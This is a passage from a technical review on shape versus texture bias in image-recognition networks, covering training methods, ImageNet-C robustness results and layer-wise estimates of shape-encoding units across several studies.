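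Another method takes less compute and leaves the filters unchanged. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) took a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and spread out the positions that its pooling step compares. A 3 by 3 block then spans 5 by 5 positions, so later layers draw on a wider part of the image. They froze all the convolution weights and trained only a new final layer on each of six small datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column shows a network that was trained on ImageNet with its filters, rather than its pooling, spread out.

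| Dataset | Standard | Wider pooling | Wider filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

Sawada and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards shape, but they did not measure shape bias on cue-conflict images. Wider pooling helped on only two datasets, and it hurt on sketches, the most shape-dominated of the six by their own measure. The losses may also have occurred because the frozen filters had never been trained on such widely pooled maps. The network with wider filters did not have that problem, and it improved on every dataset except dog breeds.

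### Changing the objective

Hermann and colleagues compared several training objectives that use no labels. They froze the trained filters and fitted new final layers to ImageNet's labels. With ResNet-50, ordinary supervised training gave a shape bias of 21.9%. A network trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, and one trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture scored 14.4%.

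SimCLR scored highest among the label-free methods, at 37.0%. It trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar features for different pictures. The alterations include strong colour distortion and blur. A supervised network trained with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so they can account for SimCLR's lead without its objective.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, found a much larger effect when they changed only the objective. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a picture x. A generative model learns p(x), how probable the picture itself is. The two add up to a model of pictures and labels together:

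log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

One network can compute both terms, so Chang Ortega and colleagues trained copies of the same architecture on the same data and varied only the terms' weights. Shape bias rose steadily with the weight on p(x), reaching nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks. They argue that a classifier can succeed using local texture, but a generative model has to assign high probability to images that are coherent as a whole.

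The ImageNet networks trained on compressed codes from a separate, pretrained network instead of on pixels, which made the computation feasible. The codes were the same for every weighting, so they cannot explain the rise, but the effect could be smaller or larger in a network trained directly on the photographs.

### Adding language

Language could teach a network which classes resemble each other, something a bare label does not convey. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested this idea with ordinary labelled pictures and a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. In their explicit method, the language model turns a description of each class into a list of numbers. For a batch of N pictures, the program builds one table of similarities between the network's features, S<sub>v</sub>, and another between the descriptions, S<sub>l</sub>.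 Training then minimises

L = L<sub>cls</sub> + λ · ‖S<sub>v</sub> − S<sub>l</sub>‖² / N²

where L<sub>cls</sub> is the usual classification error and λ sets the influence of language. If the descriptions of two classes are alike, the network is under pressure to give their pictures similar features. The implicit method has no extra term. It passes the features through a frozen block of the language model on their way to the classifier.

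On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 65.6% with explicit guidance and to 60.0% with implicit guidance. Both methods also shifted the network markedly from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet. Because the training images stayed the same, these results are better evidence that language has an effect than a comparison between a small classifier and a huge model trained on captions.

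*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) compared the shape bias of eleven vision-language models with that of their own image encoders. These models join an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures. Only four differed significantly from their encoders, two with a higher shape bias and two with a lower one, so adding a language model after the encoder has no consistent effect on the bias.

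The wording of the question has a more predictable effect on the bias. Gavrikov and colleagues moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy, by asking for shape or texture and having another language model search for effective prompts. They ran the search on the test images, so typical prompts may not achieve this range. The result also shows that the encoder passes on both shape and texture cues, and that the answer depends partly on how the language model uses them.

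### How much each part contributes

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter most, and they count augmentation as part of the data. In their experiments, augmentation changed one architecture's bias by 43 points, while replacing convolution with attention changed it by 3. Lu and colleagues report that their schedule raised shape bias in all eight of the other architectures they tried, including transformers. The generative experiments are the main reason to suspect that the objective matters more than Hermann and colleagues found.

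The evidence that ImageNet's many dog breeds force networks to use texture is weaker. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ecoset, which has everyday categories, still had a shape bias of only 0.34. Networks that learned their filters without labels also mostly followed texture, though their final layers were trained on ImageNet's classes. Fine-grained labels may add to the bias, but ordinary photographs seem to be enough to produce it.

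### Large vision models

Large models trained on web images follow shape more often than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, but most do so much less often than people. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, and a version that many vision-language models use as their encoder has a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues measured between 52.9% and 73.8% for vision-language models answering multiple-choice questions, compared with 96% for people. Scale also seems to help. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to human shape bias at the time.

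The only scores at the human level came from image generators used as classifiers. Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, had a shape bias of 99%. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* suggests that training on noisy pictures may push such models towards coarse structure. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen first shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, removing much of the fine texture. When they blurred or shrank the test images for a large CLIP model, its shape bias rose steadily from 60% without any retraining. Imagen's score is therefore poor evidence that training a model to generate images increases its shape bias, though shrinking the input cannot explain the results of Chang Ortega and colleagues, whose networks all received the same input.

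A high score on cue-conflict images is also weak evidence that a large model can see a shape spread across a whole scene. On IllusionBench, Lu and colleagues explicitly asked three large models to identify the hidden shape. Gemini 2.0 Flash found it in 21.2% of the pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%, all below the 36.2% of the ResNet-50 trained on the developmental schedule. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

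## Whether shape bias makes networks more robust

Geirhos and colleagues had reason to expect that a network that relies on shape would cope better with distorted images. Noise, rain and snow easily disturb fine texture, but an elephant seen through snow keeps its outline. People rely on shape and recognise distorted images well, so a network that relies on shape might too.

Geirhos et al. tested the ordinary ResNet-50 and the SIN-trained one on pictures with added noise, lower contrast, or missing fine or coarse detail. The SIN-trained network did better on all of these except blurred pictures, and came close to human accuracy, without having trained on any of the distortions. This was surprising because the same group had found that training a network on one distortion generally does not protect it against others.

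However, retraining both shifted the network toward shape and exposed it to images in a wide variety of painted styles. Either change could explain the extra robustness.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

The standard test for this kind of robustness is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes in five severities, which gives 75 versions of the validation set. Researchers are not supposed to train on these 15 corruptions, so the benchmark includes four others for tuning a method.

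Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across corruptions. The corruption error (CE) therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption c,

CE<sub>c</sub> = (E<sub>1,c</sub> + E<sub>2,c</sub> + E<sub>3,c</sub> + E<sub>4,c</sub> + E<sub>5,c</sub>) / (A<sub>1,c</sub> + A<sub>2,c</sub> + A<sub>3,c</sub> + A<sub>4,c</sub> + A<sub>5,c</sub>)

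where E<sub>s,c</sub> is the network's top-1 error rate at severity s and A<sub>s,c</sub> is AlexNet's. In an invented example, a network has error rates of 30, 35, 45, 60 and 75% in fog, and AlexNet has 50, 60, 70, 85 and 95%. The network's corruption error for fog is 245 / 360, or 68%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better.

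A network can get a good mCE by being accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images to measure only the error that corruption adds. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It beats AlexNet on corrupted images because it starts from a much lower error, but it loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet.

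### The 2019 networks on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks ran the benchmark on Geirhos and colleagues' four ResNet-50 networks. The table shows his results alongside the shape biases that Gavrikov and Keuper measured. The last four columns show the average corruption error for each group.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 21 | 76.7 | 81.3 | 80.3 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
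| SIN | 81 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 76.7 |
| SIN+IN | 35 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| SIN+IN, then IN (Shape-ResNet) | 20 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 67.2 | 74.2 |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias has the worst mCE, and the most robust network still follows texture about two-thirds of the time. Shape-ResNet has almost the same shape bias as the ordinary network, but its mCE is 2.9 points lower, so it kept some of the robustness after losing the preference for shape.

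The SIN-trained network misclassifies 39.8% of clean photographs, against 23.9% for the ordinary network, but the two are about level on corrupted ones. Corruption therefore reduces the SIN-trained network's accuracy much less. Its high error under changed brightness, 79.0 against 56.6, is probably due to its higher error on clean photographs, because brightness is the easiest corruption for the ordinary network.

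The handicap does not fully explain the results. Training on SIN alone gave large gains on all three kinds of noise, but it raised the error for defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8 and for zoom blur from 79.9 to 90.9. This pattern fits Geirhos and colleagues' suggestion that the network relies on sharp edges. The SIN-trained network also had a higher error under JPEG compression, 89.3 against 76.8 for the ordinary network. Adding photographs to the training set removed most of these weaknesses. The SIN+IN network beat the ordinary one on 13 of the 15 corruptions and did slightly worse on zoom blur and brightness.

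An improvement of 7.4 points is substantial, but a change of architecture can match it. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNeXt-50, trained only on photographs, had an mCE of 68.2, though it is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on clean images. The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2.

### Separating shape from variety

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, built training sets that would raise shape bias without the variety of styles, or supply the variety while keeping the original textures. They worked with 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including African elephant, teapot and trolley bus, which gave them 25,784 training pictures and 1,000 validation pictures. Their main network was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Besides photographs and SIN, they used these sets:

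- Edge maps, in which a network trained to find contours reduces each photograph to a black-and-white drawing of its edges.
- Stylised edge maps, in which AdaIN applies the style of a painting to the drawing.
- Photographs styled by other photographs from the same 20 classes, instead of by paintings.
- Blends, in which each pixel is the average of a stylised edge map and the original photograph.

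An edge map contains contours and no texture, so training on edge maps should push a network towards shape at least as strongly as stylisation does. But each photograph has only one edge map, and all edge maps look alike, so they add little variety to the training data. Blending a photograph with its stylised version should push the network less towards shape, because an elephant's skin, for example, is still visible and still predicts the label. However, the random brushwork over the skin makes the training images more varied.

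They also found a way to change style inside the network, which they call style randomization. Before each of ResNet-18's four stages, it replaces every channel's mean and standard deviation with random numbers:

X̂ = σ̂ · (X − μ) / σ + μ̂

Here μ and σ are the channel's own mean and standard deviation, σ̂ is a random number between 0.1 and 1, and μ̂ is one between −1 and 1. This is the AdaIN formula with random numbers in place of a painting's statistics. When the training pictures were ordinary photographs, this method raised the number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 86. It also made the network more dependent on layout, as accuracy on pictures cut into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled fell from 67% to 42%.

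For the altered sets, each network trained on altered pictures alone for 75 epochs, then on equal numbers of altered pictures and photographs for another 75, with the first layer frozen. In the second 75 epochs, errors on edge maps counted a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on photographs. All the networks ended with about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so unlike the 2019 networks, they can be compared on corrupted pictures without adjusting for lower accuracy on clean ones.

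Mummadi and colleagues measured shape bias by counting answers on the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belong to the 20 classes. The shape-bias column gives the usual ratio, calculated from their counts. Mean corruption accuracy is the average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and five severities, so higher is better.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Mean corruption accuracy (%) |
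|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs (SIN) | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then SIN | 62 | 5 | 93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered robustness. The blends gave half as many shape answers as the edge maps but the highest robustness. Every network trained on stylised pictures reached at least 71% robustness, while the other two scored below 65%.

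Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as strong data augmentation and that the extra shape bias is a by-product. The stylised pictures stay close to natural photographs but vary greatly in appearance, which teaches the network to ignore changes in appearance. Two further results are consistent with this. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. And when they varied the proportions of the blend, robustness fell as the pictures approached either all photograph or all stylised edges.

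Two details of the table complicate the result. Mummadi and colleagues rank the edge-map network as more shape-biased than the SIN network because it gives more shape answers, but the usual ratio reverses the order, since the SIN network almost never answers with the texture. Also, the row for photographs matches their results without style randomization, while the row for edge maps matches their results with it. With style randomization in both, shape answers rise from 18 to 46, not from 11 to 46. The table still counts against the idea that robustness follows shape bias, because the edge-map network beats the blend network on both measures of shape but is 17 points less robust.

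A more serious objection is that the edge-map network may have learned to use outlines for pictures that look like drawings and texture for pictures that look like photographs. In the second stage, it saw photographs with their textures intact, and they dominated its training. A corrupted photograph still looks more like a photograph than a drawing, so the network would then use texture for it. The experiment therefore shows that a preference for shape on cue-conflict images does not bring robustness, but it doesn't show whether relying on shape in photographs would.

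The small scale is another limitation, which Mummadi and colleagues partly addressed by repeating the experiment on other networks. The table gives mean corruption accuracy in percent, again for 20 classes.

| Network | Photographs | Edge maps | SIN | Blends | Edge maps, then SIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 57.8 | 50.8 | 72.9 | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 72.3 |
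| DenseNet-121 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.5 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 |

The blends lost their narrow lead over SIN but stayed within about two points of it, while giving far fewer shape answers. Training on edge maps and then on SIN gave the most shape answers in every network, but it was always less robust than SIN without the edge maps. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes, adding the edge-map stage also raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered mean corruption accuracy from 52.4% to 47.7%.

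Mummadi and colleagues isolated the effect of style most cleanly by training DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 on photographs blended with plain edge maps instead of stylised ones. DenseNet-121 reached 65.0% with plain edges, barely above the 62.7% it reached with photographs alone, but 79.0% with stylised edges. Nobody has reported the full set of comparisons on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

### Comparisons across many networks

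If shape bias made networks robust, robust networks should tend to have more of it, however they were trained. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* tests this on its 48 ResNet-50 networks. They include the three 2019 networks trained on stylised pictures, others trained with different augmentations or without labels, and a large group trained adversarially, on pictures with tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the network.

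Gavrikov and Keuper averaged each network's accuracy over several tests of four kinds: ordinary photographs, robustness (corrupted pictures and naturally difficult photographs), unfamiliar renderings such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial attacks. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on two measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

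Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs, probably in part because fine-grained classes have similar shapes. In the 2021 paper *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, more shape bias reduced accuracy mostly on these classes, and much less when a network only had to identify the broad category.

Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias did not correlate significantly with performance on the robustness tests. It correlated moderately with accuracy on unfamiliar renderings, which makes sense because a sketch lacks the texture of a photograph. However, one of the rendering tests is SIN itself, which favours networks trained on stylised pictures. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best on renderings and adversarial attacks, and those with a higher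 or lower bias did worse.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest why earlier studies found stronger links between shape bias and robustness. Some compared networks with different architectures, which can affect both separately, and others used only one benchmark or one kind of training. Their own study is limited because its adversarially trained networks are all very similar, and because a correlation across trained networks cannot prove or rule out a causal effect.

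Noise in the measure of shape bias adds further uncertainty, because it can hide real correlations. Kim and colleagues tested three networks trained to favour shape. They found no significant shift towards shape with the cue-conflict score (p = 0.181), but they did with their own benchmark (p = 0.018).

### Why blur is different

An average over 15 corruptions can hide opposite effects. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) trained two ResNet-50 networks on 128 ImageNet classes, half of them animals and half man-made objects. They made one network shape-biased by replacing about half of its training pictures with edge drawings or similar maps that suppress repeated detail, and the other texture-biased by replacing about half with shuffled patches.

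Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the shape-biased network classified 45.6% of the pictures correctly and the texture-biased one 41.3%. The shape-biased network had a large advantage on noise. With impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, it scored 25.7% against 15.4%. But the texture-biased network did better on elastic stretching and all four kinds of blur, scoring 50.8% against 44.2% on zoom blur. Blurring smears an outline and stretching bends it, so shape is the less dependable cue there. Qiu and colleagues add that such pictures also resemble shuffled ones more closely, which would favour the texture-biased network for a reason unrelated to texture.

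The first experiment compared the two networks only with each other, so it does not show whether either bias beats ordinary training. A second experiment, using an augmentation method called AugMix that applies random chains of simple alterations, included a network without a deliberate bias. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was 58.1% with only colour changes, which should teach shape, and 55.4% with only alterations that move or rotate the picture, which should teach texture. The full mixture gave 61.5%, though it was not the best of the three on every corruption.

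Whether shape or texture is the more robust cue also depends on the object. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on only edge-type pictures (shape) or only shuffled pictures (texture). On corrupted images, the shape network did better on man-made objects (33% against 20%), and the texture network did slightly better on animals (26% against 24%). A mug has the same shape whatever its colour, while many mammals have similar bodies but different coats.

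These results suggest that the best amount of shape bias varies with the test. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) reports this for domain generalisation, in which a network is tested on kinds of picture that were absent from its training. As the researchers strengthened the shape bias, accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at a different point for each kind of picture. They describe the goal as a "sweet spot" between shape and texture. They measured shape bias by the error on shuffled pictures, not by the cue-conflict score.

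### Recent work that still links shape to robustness

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still present shape bias as a way to make networks more robust, sometimes without testing the link. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites many studies as having found this link, reports that its method increases shape bias, and evaluates the method on 17 sets of unusual images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports cutting a ResNet-50's texture bias from 55.1% to 29.7% by adding a branch that penalises texture features, and also tests the network on synthetic noise. Other studies find a texture bias of about 78% in an ordinary ResNet-50, far above the 55.1% starting figure, so the results are hard to compare.

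Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried two additions to the training objective. One makes a network's early responses to a picture similar to its responses to a blurred copy, and the other makes the features of pictures from the same class more alike. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, they raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 68.3% to 68.6% and 69.1%, respectively. The blur-based method gained 1.9 points on blurred pictures and lost 1.9 on noisy ones. A competing design, with no stated aim of increasing shape bias, reached 70.3%. Ranabhat and colleagues did not measure shape bias, so we can't tell whether it was responsible for their small gains.

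In *The Shape of Events*, the most thorough recent study, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used an event camera as the source of shape information. The camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so moving edges produce a strong signal and plain areas produce none. They took a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor, then trained a ResNet-34 on the original photographs to predict both the correct labels and the class probabilities that the event network gave for the same pictures. They compared this "event-distilled" network with others of the same architecture, including one that learned in the same way from a network trained on edge maps.

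All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns give top-1 accuracy. The noise affects only the finest detail in the image.

| Training of ResNet-34 | Shape bias | Clean photographs | With fine-grained noise | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2 | 73.9 | 44.3 | 23.7 |
| Event-distilled | 37.5 | 69.7 | 57.5 | 28.1 |
| Distilled from edge maps | 27.0 | 71.1 | 35.6 | 27.9 |
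| SIN+IN | 42.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 | 30.8 |
| Adversarial | 57.2 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 21.3 |
| Added random noise | 25.8 | 74.4 | 58.2 | 25.4 |

Edge maps again raised shape bias and made the network less robust to noise, this time on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and with a different training method from the 2021 study. Training with random noise barely changed shape bias but improved accuracy on noisy pictures by 13.9 points. Adversarial training produced the most shape-biased network and the most noise-resistant one, but it did worse than ordinary training on sketches, where using shape should matter most.

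Kihara and colleagues argue that a network learns from event data to depend on edges, and they show that this can help or hurt its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the event-distilled network kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary one under JPEG compression. It kept less under severe pixelation, which breaks contours into steps, and showed a similar weakness under contrast changes and elastic stretching. Kihara and colleagues claim that only the event-distilled network improved on colour changes, sketches, noise and transfer to new tasks together, not that robustness to noise requires event data. With a stronger training recipe for both networks, those four advantages shrank but remained, and the event-distilled network lost 5.1 points of accuracy on clean photographs.

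### What each side can claim

There is strong evidence that training on stylised pictures together with photographs makes networks more robust. The gain appears in the 2019 networks, in every architecture that Mummadi and colleagues tried, and in Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34. The case for shape bias is also supported by the tendency of shape-biased networks to do better on sketches and other pictures without natural textures. Adversarial training is an exception, because it raises the shape-bias score without improving the recognition of sketches.

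Geirhos and colleagues' explanation for the gain on corrupted pictures has held up less well. The edge-map networks show that raising the shape-bias score is not enough to make a network robust, and training with random noise shows that a network can become robust to noise without a large increase in the score. The comparison with people is also weaker now, since Wolff and colleagues note that models outperform humans on some corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a study of corruption robustness, still lists texture bias as a major explanation in the field, but it also cites Gavrikov and Keuper's evidence against several assumptions of this kind.

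These experiments do not show that using shape never helps. Nearly all of them measure preference on cue-conflict images, and a network can prefer shape there without relying on it in a snowy photograph. Kihara and colleagues also shuffled image patches. Their SIN+IN network was much more robust to noise than the ordinary one, but it lost accuracy at about the same rate when patches were shuffled, so it did not depend more on the layout of objects. In a smaller experiment by Mummadi and colleagues, shuffling patches reduced the SIN network's accuracy more than the ordinary one's, so the two studies disagree about what kind of shape, if any, stylised training teaches.

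A cleaner test would keep the variety of the images fixed and change only how well shape predicts the label. Li and colleagues' blended photographs come close, because only the labels differ between networks.

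## How much shape information each layer holds

Retraining ResNet-50 on stylised images may have changed its activations, or only how its final classifier weighs them. To find out which, researchers have measured how much each layer's activations depend on shape and on texture. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) does this in the most detail for the 2019 networks. It defines shape as an object's two-dimensional silhouette, excluding the internal contours that the 2019 definition included.

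### Estimating the number of shape and texture units

A unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to two pictures with the same shape but different textures. Islam and colleagues took single-object photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. They used AdaIN to apply five textures, chosen from a set of texture photographs, to every picture. A shape pair is one photograph in two of the textures. A texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object, such as a bus and a sheep, in the same texture.

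For each unit, they calculated the correlation between its responses a and b to the two pictures of a pair, across many pairs:

ρ = Cov(a, b) / √(Var(a) · Var(b))

A unit that responds to bird outlines gives high values for both pictures of a bird and low values for both pictures of a bus, so its ρ over shape pairs is close to 1. Its ρ over texture pairs is close to 0.

The correlation stands in for mutual information, the amount that one response reveals about the other. If the unit's responses follow a bell curve, the mutual information is at least

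−½ log(1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.6, 1 − ρ² is 0.64, and the bound is 0.22 with natural logarithms, or 0.32 bits. For ρ = 0.9 it is 1.20 bits, and for ρ = 0 it is zero. The bound is exact when the two responses have a joint normal distribution. Responses in a ResNet can't have exactly this distribution, because the network sets negative values to zero.

Islam and colleagues then convert the correlations into numbers of units, using a method from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020). The method adds up the correlations of all units to get one score for shape and one for texture, and gives a fixed score to a "residual" that covers everything else. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, then splits the 2,048 units of the last stage among the three.

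The formula as printed can't have produced the published counts. It gives the residual a score of 2,048, the highest sum possible, and after exponentiation the residual would take practically every unit. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, print a version that averages the correlations over the units instead and gives the residual a score of 1:

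N<sub>shape</sub> = 2048 · e<sup>s</sup> / (e<sup>s</sup> + e<sup>t</sup> + e)

Here s and t are the average correlations over shape pairs and texture pairs. This version does yield counts of the published size.

A unit count means little on its own. If a layer ignored both shape and texture, s and t would be zero, and the formula would still assign 1 / (1 + 1 + 2.72), or 21%, of the units to each, which is 434 units. The counts are shares of a layer and can't be traced to individual units. Esser and colleagues devised the estimate to decide how many dimensions each concept should get in a transformed copy of the activations, and they stress that a single unit usually helps represent several concepts.

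### The last stage of the retrained networks

Islam and colleagues published counts for three of the 2019 networks. *Maximizing Mutual Shape Information* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on a new training method, added the SIN+IN network and shape-bias scores on cue-conflict images that the team made with AdaIN. The table converts that paper's SIN+IN percentages into units. The two correlation columns come from solving the averaged formula for s and t.

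| Training | Shape units | Texture units | Implied s | Implied t | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 21.8 |
| SIN | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 79.8 |
| SIN+IN | about 485 | about 500 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 39.3 |
| SIN+IN, then IN (Shape-ResNet) | 376 | 640 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 22.9 |

Training only on stylised images changes the last stage from having twice as many texture units as shape units to having slightly more shape units. The correlations suggest a larger change than the counts do. When the same object appears in two different textures, the average unit's responses are barely correlated in the ordinary network but moderately correlated in the network trained on stylised images. Retraining therefore changed the activations, so a reweighted final classifier can't fully explain the shift from texture to shape.

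The negative values arise because the two pictures of a shape pair always have different textures from the same set of five. If a unit responds only to texture, a high response to one picture makes a lower response to the other more likely, and its expected correlation is −0.25.

The SIN+IN network's last stage resembles the SIN-trained network's much more than the ordinary network's, yet the SIN+IN network has half the shape bias of the SIN-trained one. Much of the difference in behaviour between these two networks must therefore arise in a part the estimate doesn't cover, perhaps the final classifier. Fine-tuning on photographs then lowers the shape share from 23.7% to 18.4%, so it changes the activations as well.

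The 2022 training method tests more directly whether shape bias rises with the estimated shape share. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards a high correlation between two stylised versions of the same photograph, which is nearly what the estimate measures. For a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures, the shape share rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, but shape bias rose only from 79.8% to 83.1%. When the network was trained on both sets, the share rose from 23.7% to 32.7% and the bias from 39.3% to 51.9%.

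Oliveira and colleagues applied the estimate to 624 ImageNet-trained networks, including transformers, and divided the number of shape units by the total number of shape and texture units. This ratio had a moderate correlation of 0.66 with shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Networks with more shape units had correspondingly fewer texture units (r = −0.91), which the researchers interpreted as competition between the two kinds of feature. The formula makes that result more likely, because the shares must add up to 100% and the residual share was between 50% and 55% in nearly every network.

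The estimate ranks networks sensibly. BagNets, which see only small patches, have 276 to 284 shape units and 825 to 841 texture units. Deeper ResNets have slightly more shape units, with 371 in ResNet-152. Training on SIN increases the number of shape units from 729 to 1,119 in AlexNet and from 710 to 1,090 in VGG-16, as it also does in ResNet-50. Network Dissection, which labels a unit by the human-named concept its activation map overlaps most, also finds more texture units in networks with smaller receptive fields, apart from the smallest BagNet. Islam and colleagues accept that the absolute numbers depend on arbitrary settings in both methods.

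### Stage by stage

Islam and colleagues repeated the estimate for each of the five stages of layers in ResNet-50. The table gives the estimated percentage of units in each stage assigned to shape and to texture.

| Stage | IN: shape | IN: texture | SIN: shape | SIN: texture | Shape-ResNet: shape | Shape-ResNet: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 12.5 | 42.2 | 12.5 | 42.2 |
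| 2 | 14.1 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 40.6 | 14.1 | 40.6 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 39.5 | 14.8 | 39.5 |
| 4 | 15.3 | 37.9 | 17.7 | 34.7 | 17.7 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 17.0 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 23.3 | 18.4 | 31.2 |

The first three stages hold nearly the same amount of shape information in all three networks. The SIN-trained network holds 2.4 points more than the ordinary network in stage 4 and 9.2 points more in stage 5. After 60 epochs of training on photographs, Shape-ResNet still matches the SIN-trained network in stage 4, but its stage 5 has returned most of the way to the ordinary network's level. Since Shape-ResNet answers by texture about as often as the ordinary network, the shift in stage 4 is evidently not enough to change the answers.

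The estimated shape share for stage 1, 12.5%, is about what a stage that responds to texture alone would get. For such a stage, the averaged formula gives about 13%, using an average texture correlation near 1 and the −0.25 that texture-only units produce over shape pairs. This makes it doubtful that a moderate share of units encodes shape even in the early stages, as Islam and colleagues conclude.

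The early stages may also be alike partly because of how the networks began. The 2019 SIN-trained network started from ImageNet weights, so its early filters may have changed little. Islam and colleagues don't say which trained copies they used for these tables. They say the counts in their training curves differ slightly from the tables because they trained those networks themselves, from scratch. They also quote the 2019 shape-bias scores for the SIN-trained networks and credit the SIN-trained AlexNet to Geirhos and colleagues. The tables therefore almost certainly describe the released 2019 networks, including their pretrained start.

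This matters little for the last stage, because the networks trained from scratch ended with similar counts. Whether it matters for the early stages is unknown, because Islam and colleagues plotted only stage 5 for the SIN network trained from scratch. In AlexNet, the change appears before the final layers. The share of shape units in its first two convolutional layers differs by less than half a percentage point between IN and SIN training, but the third layer has 23.9% shape units after SIN training and 20.6% after IN training.

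### When shape appears during training

Islam and colleagues saved 18 versions of each network trained from scratch, between epoch 0 and epoch 90. At the start of training, the last stage is very sensitive to texture. During training, the texture share falls and the shape share rises, whether the network is trained on photographs or stylised pictures. The shape share rises faster and further with stylised pictures, and it hardly rises in stage 4 of the network trained on photographs.

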